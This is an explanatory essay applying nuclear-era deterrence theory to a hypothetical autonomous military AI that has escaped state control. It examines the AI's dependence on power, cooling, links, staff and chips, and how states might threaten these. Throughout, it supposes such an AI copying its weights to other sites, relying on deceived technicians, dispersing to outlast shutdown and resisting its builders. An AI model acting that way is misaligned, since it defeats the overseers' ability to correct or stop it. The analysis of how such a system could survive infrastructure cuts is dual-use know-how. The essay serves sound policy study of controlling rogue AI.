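# Deterring an autonomous military AI by threatening its computing, energy and infrastructure

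## What would it mean to deter a military AI through its infrastructure?

An autonomous military AI is an AI system with military power that pursues its own goals and no longer takes orders from the state that built it. No such system exists as of December 2026. Armed forces today have AI tools designed to serve a government's ends. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, lists software that sifts intelligence, software that advises commanders or makes some decisions for them, drones and other weapons with AI on board, and programs for cyber attack and defense.

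An AI with its own goals would still run on physical equipment. It would need chips in data centers, electricity, communication lines, spare parts, and people or robots to make repairs. States can threaten all of these. A threat would deter the AI if it made the AI expect to do worse by acting, and the AI refrained for that reason.

The theory of deterrence developed around nuclear weapons, and much of its vocabulary comes from two American books of the 1960s. In *Deterrence and Defense*, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1961) tried to combine two ideas that writers on strategy had kept apart, discouraging an attack and repelling one. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his argument, the same weapons served both purposes until the arrival of long-range bombers and then nuclear weapons. A bomber force could wreck an enemy's cities and still be unable to stop its troops.

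The distinction between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial is associated with Glenn Snyder. Punishment threatens to destroy something the actor values after it acts, while denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. A government that faces punishment may therefore expect to win but suffer for it afterward. The distinction mattered in practice in Europe during the Cold War. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, counts the credibility of American threats of punishment among the main strategic problems NATO faced.

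The main distinction in the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) is between brute force, which takes something, and coercion, which makes the opponent give it up. In the opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling observed that force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, whereas a threat to hurt needs a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose. On this account, a threat could work against an AI that cannot feel pain, provided it has something to lose. Womack argues in *Contra Schelling* that power now lies with too many actors for Cold War coercion to work well, but still calls Schelling's book the clearest argument for the logic behind American and Russian coercive diplomacy.

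### Four uses of one data center

Suppose an autonomous military AI commands a fleet of armed drones and is deciding whether to seize a port. It coordinates the drones from a large data center, which several states could hit with missiles or cut off from the grid. Those states could use the data center in four ways.

A defender could threaten to punish the AI by destroying its data center with missiles if its drones take a port. Carrying out the threat would not win back the port, so the threat can work only if it convinces the AI beforehand that the port is not worth the loss. That requires the AI to care about losing the building or what it does there.

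The states could also threaten the data center to make the plan fail. If the drones cannot fly in formation without the data center, and the states can cut its power within minutes of take-off, the AI has reason to expect the attack to fail. This is deterrence by denial, and it depends much less on what the AI values. An AI that wanted the port but did not value data centers for their own sake would still see little point in attacking.

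Once the drones hold the port, deterrence has failed and the states' task becomes what Schelling called compellence, which means making an opponent stop or undo something already under way. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explained why this is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the opponent has to make the first move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, and the side that makes it generally has to start hurting the opponent before anyone believes it. The demand is also vaguer, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. And the side applying the pressure has to be able to stop it when the opponent complies, or the opponent gains nothing by complying.

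That last requirement affects which target to choose. Schelling's landlord gets rid of a tenant by turning off the water and electricity. This is slow, but it provokes less violence than removing the family by force and leaves the decision to the tenant. States that switch off a data center's power can restore it the day the drones leave, but they can't restore it that quickly if they have blown up its transformers.

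The fourth use is disabling the AI, which means stopping it by force, whatever it decides. This is not deterrence, though Schelling used the example of jail to show how easily the two are confused. A large number of people behind bars is a sign of success if jail is meant to keep criminals off the street, but if it is meant to frighten people out of crime, success means that few have to go there. Similarly, a state that wants to disable a military AI succeeds by destroying its data centers, whereas deterrence has succeeded if they are still standing years later.

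*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines ways to disable a rogue AI. Vermeer defines a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, in which AI operates outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. He looks for measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with global reach, and finds none that is likely to be reliable. He sets aside more local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade" the AI, but calls these excluded strategies "likely critical elements" of an overall response.

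Vermeer also left out missile or bomb attacks on power and compute (the processing capacity of the chips on which AI runs) because they would be hard to scale to the whole globe. That is a good reason to doubt that such attacks could disable an AI with copies on every continent, but a weaker reason to doubt that threatening them could deter it. A threat can work without reaching every machine if it covers enough of what the AI would mind losing.

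Lonergan comes closer to the idea of a threat, suggesting that states might influence an adversary by holding at risk the energy, data centers and chips that advanced AI needs. But the adversary here is a government or a firm developing the technology, and the AI itself makes no decision.

### Why the hostage has to stay intact

Schelling wrote in the opening chapter that the power to hurt "is most successful when held in reserve", because the opponent is moved by damage still to come. In a later chapter, which Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic, noisy* (2026) excerpts at length, he applied the point to nuclear war. In June 1962 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, had proposed that even in an all-out war the United States should aim at Soviet forces and spare Soviet cities. Schelling read this as a policy of holding the cities hostage. A surviving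 city gives leverage over the government that wants to keep it, and destroying every city at once would give up the main threat that might bring that government to terms. He found the same idea in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta advises treating the enemy's land as a hostage, "all the more valuable the better it is looked after".

A state that wanted leverage over a military AI by threatening its data centers would have to leave most of them running, because it can't threaten the ones it has already destroyed. A limited strike may still help by showing that the threat is serious.

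Schelling's argument for sparing cities assumed that destroying them at once would make no decisive difference to what the enemy could do at that moment. That assumption does not hold for a data center that the AI is using to fly its drones, which is a weapon as well as a hostage. Every day the states spare it, the AI can use it to fight or to copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to machines elsewhere. On this reasoning, better hostages would be things the AI wants for later but does not need this week, such as a chip factory or a data center that it uses for training new models while other sites run the finished ones. However, the AI may not mind losing those as much.

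Attacking an AI's communications poses a related problem. Schelling saw a dilemma in whether to destroy an enemy's command system in war, because doing so weakens the enemy's forces but may leave nobody with the authority to stop them. Similarly, if an attack cut the links between an AI's sites, its drones might keep following their last instructions, and the part of the system that had received the states' terms might no longer control them.

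### A condition for deterrence

A short calculation shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose the act the states want to prevent would succeed with probability q and, if it succeeded, bring the AI a gain of G. If the states strike its infrastructure, the AI loses L. It expects them to strike with probability c if it acts and r if it refrains.

Acting is then worth q × G − c × L on average. Refraining is worth −r × L, since even an AI that keeps still runs some risk of attack. Refraining is the better choice when −r × L is greater than q × G − c × L, and moving the terms around gives the condition:

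(c − r) × L > q × G

The left side is the extra loss the AI brings on itself by acting, and the right side is its expected gain. If q = 0.6, G = 50, L = 100, c = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the extra loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40 and the expected gain is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so deterrence holds. The units are arbitrary because only the proportions matter.

| Case | c | r | L | (c − r) × L | q × G | Does deterrence hold? |
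|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Backups reduce the loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 24 | 30 | No |
| The AI expects an attack more often even if it refrains | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 30 | No |
| Backups reduce the loss, but a strike also ruins the plan | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 24 | 15 | Yes |

Backups weaken the threat even if the AI cannot intercept any missiles. If copies of its weights and spare machines elsewhere cut the loss, L, from 100 to 60, the left side falls to 24 and the AI does better by acting. With the other numbers unchanged, L must exceed 75 to deter it. The states could compensate for the backups by making a strike more certain, but they would have to raise c above 0.6. Destroying infrastructure too early weakens the threat in the same way. If the states had already destroyed half of what they could threaten, L would be 50 and the left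 side 20.

The case with r = 0.3 is less intuitive because the threat is no weaker. The missiles are as accurate as before and the AI has as much to lose, but it now thinks that holding back will not protect it. Assurance, the promise not to attack an actor that refrains, keeps r low, and Schelling treated it as half of any threat. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies that stopping will prevent the shot. In the example, r has to stay below 0.2 for deterrence to work. If r reaches c, the left side is zero and no loss is large enough to deter. This arithmetic explains Schelling's remark that the prospect of certain death gives a victim no choice. He added that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has a stronger incentive to strike, and to strike sooner.

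This puts deterring the AI at odds with disabling it. A government that regards an uncontrolled military AI as intolerable will want the means to destroy it at the first opportunity, and will probably prepare them. Those preparations can raise c, which helps deterrence, but they can just as easily raise r if the AI concludes that the states intend to use them however it behaves. Schelling thought that assurances become more credible over time, as long as one side stays back and the other holds its fire. A human government might point to decades of keeping its word to another government, but it would start with no such record with a new kind of adversary.

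Denial lowers q, the operation's chance of success. Suppose a strike comes half the time, and always early enough to ruin the operation. Then q drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the expected gain from 30 to 15. Deterrence now holds even with the backups, as the last row of the table shows, and it would also hold with r at 0.3. A strike that both ruins the operation and hurts the AI is therefore a much better threat than one that arrives after the port has fallen, but it is harder to arrange because it has to come fast and hit the machines the operation depends on.

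The condition simplifies a good deal. It assumes that the AI weighs gains and losses by their probabilities and chooses the option with the larger total, with no extra aversion to very large losses. Schelling did not assume such calculation even in people, and he wanted strategists to plan for deterring frightened or desperate decisions as well as cool ones. The condition also covers only one choice at one moment. An AI that expected to need less infrastructure in a year might simply wait, and the delay would count as successful deterrence. L is the same whether the strike follows action or restraint, although an AI about to act could move its backups first and so lose less. The condition also assumes that refraining brings no benefit of its own, and that a single AI faces states that act as one.

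The harm that the states would suffer from carrying out the threat affects c rather than appearing as a separate term, because a threat that would badly hurt the side making it is harder to believe. *The Art of Commitment* gives the extreme case of pedestrians who step out in front of trucks against the lights. The pedestrians would be hurt far more than the drivers in a collision, but the drivers brake anyway.

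All of these quantities are the AI's own estimates, so a secret plan to destroy its data centers adds nothing to c. Schelling observed that the threat of damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle." He was discussing traffic, where the threat works only if a driver sees the other car, controls his own and prefers not to wreck it. A military AI would very likely notice and understand a threat, but L is harder to establish. Schelling held that a threatener needs to know what the adversary treasures, and with governments he could take much of that for granted.

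## What does a military AI need to keep running?

An autonomous military AI would need working machines to pursue any goal, and those machines need some things more urgently than others. A power interruption can crash a server in a fraction of a second, and a cooling interruption can shut it down within seconds. Cutting a network link isolates the server at once but leaves it running. A lack of staff and spare parts would probably take weeks or months to matter. A strategy of denial has to make an operation fail while it is under way, so the fastest-acting losses would suit it, but operators already guard against them for commercial reasons.

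### Inside a data center

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power, cool and connect them. The computers, called servers, stand in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. More than ten thousand data centers operate worldwide, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026. Most use general-purpose processors for ordinary work, such as storing a company's backups or hosting its software.

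An AI data center contains dense clusters of specialized chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which carry out many simple calculations at the same time. A rack in an ordinary facility draws 7 to 10 kilowatts, while one in an AI facility can draw 30 to 100 (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026, *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*). The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a whole traditional data center at 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI one at more than 100. An AI data center's demand is also much less steady than a traditional one's. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) reports repeated swings of more than half the servers' rated load within a second.

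Both kinds of data center are big, immobile and slow to rebuild, as Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, written after drones hit Russian sites in October 2026.

### Electricity

Most AI data centers draw their power from the public grid. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), essentially a bank of batteries, takes over the moment the grid fails. According to Schneider Electric's *Design considerations for the deployment of UPS systems in data centers* (2020), a power interruption of more than 20 milliseconds can crash computer systems, and recovery from a 60-second interruption can take hours or days. Schneider sells this equipment and has an interest in making outages sound serious, but *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a technical review, describes the same arrangement, with the UPS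 carrying the load for the first milliseconds to minutes.

The batteries only have to last until the backup generators take over. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) says that diesel generators take several minutes to start. Some operators evidently expect theirs to start sooner. The Substack writer jasonagee reports in *Right-Sizing UPS Runtime for the Modern Data Center* that published battery runtimes range from about one minute at the largest cloud companies to thirty minutes at some older or regulated sites.

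After that, the limit is fuel. The trade magazine Mission Critical reported that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires enough fuel on site for at least 12 hours. Schneider Electric says generators typically provide backup for days. Beyond that, the site needs deliveries. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per liter, so a 100-megawatt data center would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 large tanker trucks. A one-gigawatt campus would need 200 trucks a day. An AI that retreated to a small data center could therefore run on diesel far longer than one that tried to keep a large campus running.

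A war that cuts off grid power can also disrupt the fuel supply. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported that fighting in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and up to 80 percent elsewhere.

Some sites lack enough generators to carry their full load. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers using satellite images and permits, explains in its *Methodology* that operators often install enough backup for peak demand but sometimes install much less, a practice increasingly common at the largest AI sites. One likely reason is that a training run, unlike a payment system, can stop and resume later.

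Some data center developers are building gas-fired power plants on site because grid connections take so long. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It calculates that a plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the demand it serves to be reliable. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ireland's grid operator has required data centers above a modest size to provide generation on site or nearby since December 2025. An AI with its own gas plant would depend much less on the grid but would depend on a gas pipeline.

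It would also need batteries in normal operation to cover swings in demand. Suppose the servers at a 100-megawatt site raise their load by 50 megawatts in a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* lists ramp rates of 20 to 60 megawatts a minute for one fast-responding type of plant. At those rates the plant would take between 50 seconds and two and a half minutes to catch up, and batteries would have to fill the gap.

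On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a transmission line, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, and about 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that the grid's frequency jumped across the eastern half of North America and that control systems took longer than usual to bring it back. For comparison, Song and colleagues put Virginia's data center capacity at 11,300 megawatts. If states cut power to an AI's data centers, the servers might therefore keep running while the power supply to their neighbors became less stable.

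### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. Fans cannot remove enough of that heat from the densest AI racks, so operators pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. If the pumps stop, a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second and shut itself down, according to Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection*. The shutdown protects the chip, but the memory and other parts around it may be damaged if the heat builds up.

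Data centers back up liquid cooling with spare pumps and tanks of cooled liquid, as Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) recommends. This backup is less complete than the backup for electricity. According to Davis's *AI embraces liquid cooling, but enterprise IT is slow to follow* (2025), operators of air-cooled sites install extra cooling units, but doing the same with liquid cooling is usually uneconomical. Davis adds that liquid cooling can shorten the time servers can run on batteries. If cooling fails, software can move the work to another server or data center, so the AI's main protection may be spare compute elsewhere.

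Many cooling systems also consume water, up to 5 million gallons (19 million liters) a day at some larger sites, according to the Modern War Institute article. Local authorities can withhold it without violence, a tactic close to the one Schelling's landlord used on his tenant. Discussing local opposition to data centers, Song and colleagues report that in 2026 a utility near Detroit suspended the water supply to one of them for 12 months.

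### Links, staff and spare parts

A data center uses networks at several scales. Short cables inside the building let thousands of chips work on one problem. Fiber-optic lines, some of them undersea, connect the site to other data centers, and satellites and radio reach forces in the field. Unlike fuel, communication can't be stored, so backup means having another route. A site that loses all its routes stays cut off until someone repairs one, which can take weeks for an undersea cable.

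Communication links differ greatly in how much data they can carry. A fiber link running at 100 gigabits per second could send a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights to another site in 80 seconds. A satellite link at 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours, and a radio link at 1 megabit per second about three months. But even the radio link could carry a short order to a drone in a fraction of a second. An AI that lost its cables but kept its satellites could therefore go on giving orders, though it would take much longer to move itself to a new site.

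Staff replace failed parts, refuel generators, and maintain pumps and switches. Large clusters need this work constantly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and traced roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is about 330 faults among some 2,050 servers. If each fault had disabled one server and nobody had repaired it, about a third of the servers would still have been working after a year. Many faults clear after a restart, so the computers alone might last longer.

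The equipment around the servers may limit the AI more than the servers themselves, because one failed pump or switch can stop many working servers. The AI could postpone these losses if it had a stock of spare parts and technicians who were loyal or deceived. Without any people, it would need robots that can do the technicians' work.

### Where the compute is

Epoch AI measures a data center's size by its IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing hardware alone, and its compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI lists these as the five largest AI data centers by power in late 2026:

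| Campus | Company | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). About one in five of the ranking's data center estimates is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4, and the estimates go out of date quickly. The ranking, from November 6, still had Colossus 2 in second place at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

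Even so, no single campus holds much of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming new chips take three months to install. It expected the total, which tripled in 2025, to grow about as fast in 2026, which would bring it to around 48 million by the end of that year. Colossus 2 would then have about 3 percent of the total, and all five campuses together about 10 percent. The rest is hard to map, since Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of global AI compute, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 percent.

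Ownership and location are far more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. China's sites appear to be much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of the figure for Colossus 2.

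Cloud computing in general is also concentrated in a few places. Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) found that 20 states or metropolitan areas, 15 of them in the United States, hold 60 percent of the capacity of the big cloud and internet companies. Chip production is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all of the computing power behind leading models depends on a single chip foundry in Taiwan.

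If an American military AI stopped obeying orders, most of the compute it could use would probably be inside the United States, in data centers owned by a few companies. The US government might be able to cut it off through those companies and their electricity suppliers, without a military strike. Other governments would have to threaten sites on American territory. If the AI were Chinese, China's government might be able to cut it off domestically, while the United States would have to threaten sites in China. A Chinese military AI would probably also start with less compute.

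### Training, inference and the size of one copy

Training means building a model from data, and inference means running the finished model. The Modern War Institute article notes that training a leading model can take more than 100,000 GPUs working together. Such a cluster needs about 150 megawatts if each chip draws 700 watts and the other equipment draws a typical amount. The chips exchange results so often that placing them close together helps a great deal. Training can be split across sites, as Google did with its first Gemini model in 2023, but the links between the sites have to be very fast. Davis therefore went too far in early 2025 in considering close placement the only practical solution.

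An interruption also affects training and inference differently. Training software regularly saves its progress, so the AI would lose the work since the last save, plus the time the site is down. If inference is interrupted, the model stops answering immediately. Many AI data centers handle only one or the other, according to Huang and colleagues. A military AI could therefore do without a training site for a while, which makes such a site one of the better targets to threaten.

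Inference needs far less equipment for each copy of a model. The weights consist of numbers called parameters, and a copy needs enough memory to hold all of them plus some working space. The minimum number of servers is:

servers = size of the weights ÷ usable memory per server, rounded up

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 141 gigabytes of memory for one advanced AI chip and 288 for a newer one. A server with eight chips would have 1,128 or 2,304 gigabytes. If 30 percent goes to working space, such as for the text or sensor data the model is processing, about 790 gigabytes remain in the older server and 1,613 in the newer one.

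| Model | Size of weights (gigabytes) | Older servers per copy | Newer servers per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 5,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 10,000 | 13 | 7 |

One trillion parameters is a realistic size, since the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that large, Kimi K2, in 2025. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so the last two rows are guesses. Every row gives the minimum needed to run one copy, regardless of speed.

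The newer chip draws 1,400 watts, so a server with eight of them needs about 20 kilowatts including its other electronics, and around 27 with cooling. A modest diesel generator can supply that. A campus with the power of Colossus 2 could run about 64,000 such servers. An AI that lost the campus would lose a great many copies and a place to train its successor, but it might need only a few racks elsewhere to keep running.

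A few racks might not be enough to fight a war. One copy of the AI can handle many requests at once, but following thousands of sensor feeds and comparing alternative plans would take many copies. An AI reduced to one server would be intact but much less capable.

### Cloud, base and vehicle

Armed forces already run AI at every scale, from large cloud regions to single drones. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. Unclassified work under these contracts can run in the companies' commercial or government data centers, while secret and top-secret work runs in separate data centers with no connection to the public internet. In 2024 Microsoft installed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud of this kind for American intelligence agencies.

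Equipment used closer to the fighting is smaller. Amazon offers the US military a data center that fits in a shipping container, and Google sells a rugged server that people can carry. Aircraft can also run AI on board. In May 2024 the secretary of the US Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in a modified F-16 while AI software flew it in a mock dogfight.

Weapons carry even smaller models. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets on its own using an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. The largest version of that module has 64 gigabytes of memory and draws about 60 watts. It could not hold a model with a trillion parameters, but a model with 8 billion needs only 4 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. Software that only recognizes vehicles can be much smaller. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, which gives them a strong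 reason to have the drone's onboard computer make the final decisions.

A military AI would therefore probably consist of a planning system in data centers and many simpler systems in the field. This weakens one form of denial. In the port example, cutting the data center's power just after the drones took off would not stop the attack if they had adequate models on board. The states would have to cut the power before the AI finished planning, or stop the drones.

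Such weapons can operate independently only briefly, though. A small battery-powered drone often flies for less than an hour, and then a person or machine has to recharge it, rearm it and give it a new target. Cutting off the planning system may therefore have little effect on the first wave of an attack but considerably weaken later ones.

### When the links fail

Without communications, each part of the AI would know only what it could observe for itself and what it had learned before the break. Suppose ten drones set out to attack ten ships, one each, and every drone hits what it aims at. With working links they divide the targets and hit all ten. If the links fail and each drone picks a ship at random, the expected number of ships hit is:

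10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

The rest of the drones are wasted on ships that another drone has already struck. Identical software can make this worse, because ten copies that have the same information and rank targets the same way may all choose the same ship.

The AI could avoid much of this loss by planning ahead. If drone 1 is assigned the first ship and drone 2 the second, the drones don't need to communicate during the attack. Copies of the same model also have an advantage over human units, since each can predict fairly well what the others would do in a given situation. But the plan works less well as circumstances change. If three ships leave the harbor, the drones assigned to them will arrive to find them gone, and the planning system can't redirect the drones.

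The planning system faces a harder version of this problem when a cut separates its data centers. A site that stops receiving messages can't detect whether the others have failed or are only unreachable. If every site keeps operating on its own, two of them may send the same fleet in different directions. Distributed databases often prevent such conflicts by letting a group of sites act only if it contains more than half of all the sites. With five sites, a group of three could continue and the other two would wait. If the cuts left groups of two, two and one, none of them could act, even though every server still had power.

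To keep fighting through such a break, an AI could give each site its own forces and authority in advance. This would make it less dependent on its cables, but each site would act on its own information, so their plans would diverge even if their weights stayed identical. This would worsen Schelling's dilemma about command systems, because states trying to end the conflict might have to reach every site separately.

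## What does it need to replace worn-out or destroyed hardware?

An AI with electricity, cooling and working links would still lose hardware to wear and attack. AI chips seem to fail at a few percent a year, so an AI that could get no new ones would weaken over years. A large power transformer can run for forty years, but an AI that lost one without a spare might wait more than two years for another. Making either still takes a very large number of people in many countries.

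### From lithography machine to server

Chip factories print circuits on silicon wafers using lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography systems in 2025, including older types as well as EUV, down from 380 the year before. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028. That may not be enough, since *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reported that AI demand was exceeding supply.

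Extra money speeds this up only gradually. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and heise online's *Lithography systems* lists Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, among those that limit how fast ASML can grow. China's experience gives some idea of how hard it would be to do without ASML. China's main state chip fund has close to $100 billion to invest (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Even so, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, concludes that China can't make advanced chips cost-efficiently at scale because it lacks access to EUV machines and some other tools.

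The next link in the supply chain is the fab, the factory where chips are made. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most AI chips, has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip production. Its first Arizona fab took more than three years to go from the start of construction in 2021 to mass production in late 2024, even though TSMC had all of its usual suppliers and experienced staff.

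An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which holds the model's weights next to the processor and feeds them to it quickly. Three companies make this memory, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

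Memory and packaging have much less slack than processor production. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, laptops and other products. If an attack destroyed a quarter of the processor lines, AI companies could probably outbid phone makers for what remained. If it destroyed a quarter of the packaging lines, they would have few other buyers to outbid. The slack in processor production is likely to shrink as new AI chips move to TSMC's most advanced processes.

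The finished chips go to contract manufacturers, which mount them in servers with power supplies, network cards and cooling plates. Technicians then install the servers in a data center, which adds perhaps three months.

### How long AI chips last

About 9 percent of AI chips fail each year, according to a widely repeated estimate that Shilov derived from Meta's Llama 3 training run in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*. GPUs and their memory caused 220 of the run's 419 interruptions, which Shilov converted to a yearly failure rate for the run's chips.

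However, a memory error can interrupt a program and leave the GPU able to run it again. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which it resolved 73 percent. Meta's true rate of permanent loss was therefore probably below 9 percent, although a 54-day run on fairly new chips shows little about how they age.

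Meta has since published figures from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and traces about 32 percent of them to the GPUs and their memory. With eight GPUs in a server, that is about 3 percent of GPUs a year. Including every fault in the devices on the server's main data bus, some of which were GPUs, would raise the figure to about 5 percent. Meta's operators had kept these rates down by removing GPUs that malfunctioned.

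According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported higher hardware failure rates in its AI clusters, at 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures needed vendor repair. IBM's figure seems to cover all kinds of hardware, so it isn't directly comparable with Meta's.

Estimates of a chip's whole service life vary even more. Shilov quoted an anonymous Google architect who said GPUs last one to three years under heavy use. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the remark to what looks like a paid interview for investors, where a source has an incentive to sound certain. It compares the estimate with records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's best-cooled section, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival ranged from over 90 percent in the coolest positions to over 60 percent in the warmest.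 Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Together, the Titan records and Amazon's statement are better evidence than one anonymous remark, although Titan's chips drew much less power than current ones.

Some of the disagreement over chip lifespans is about how long a chip stays profitable to run. SpaceDaily reported that Nvidia has defended an estimate of four to six years against critics who say two or three. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center short of power may scrap a working chip because a newer one earns several times as much from the same electricity. An AI cut off from new chips would have to run its old ones until they broke.

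Suppose a fixed fraction f of the chips fails for good each year and nobody replaces them. The share left after t years is:

share left = (1 − f)^t

| Chips lost each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 97% | 91% | 86% | 74% |
| 9 percent | 91% | 75% | 62% | 39% |
| 33 percent (an average life of three years) | 67% | 30% | 14% | 2% |

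If 9 percent of its chips failed each year, the AI would still have about 62 percent of them after five years, and would take more than seven years to lose half. It could start with 60 percent more chips than it needed, and would then still have enough after five years. Old chips may fail faster than new ones, so the later columns are less certain.

The table's figures also depend on someone keeping the surviving chips in use. If one dead chip disabled a whole eight-chip server, only 47 percent of servers would be working after a year at the 9 percent rate. Moving good parts from broken servers into others can avoid most of this waste, but the AI would need people or robots to do it.

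Software can do much of the other maintenance. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips where automation resolved 43 percent of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98 percent in July, though physical repairs still had to wait for an outside company's service schedule. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days and reports one memory error that lasted 17 days because nobody was watching for it. An AI could watch its own machines constantly, and resetting a chip usually takes only a command, but the Illinois engineers also had to replace GPUs that kept failing.

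Better software could offset a slow loss of chips. Egan reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been halving about every eight months, far faster than chips wear out. But those gains came from an industry running experiments on growing amounts of compute, and an isolated AI might not match that pace.

### What a threat to fabs would put at risk

Destroying the fabs would hardly affect what an AI could do that year. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If the packaging plants survived, a processor finished the day before a strike could enter service about seven months later.

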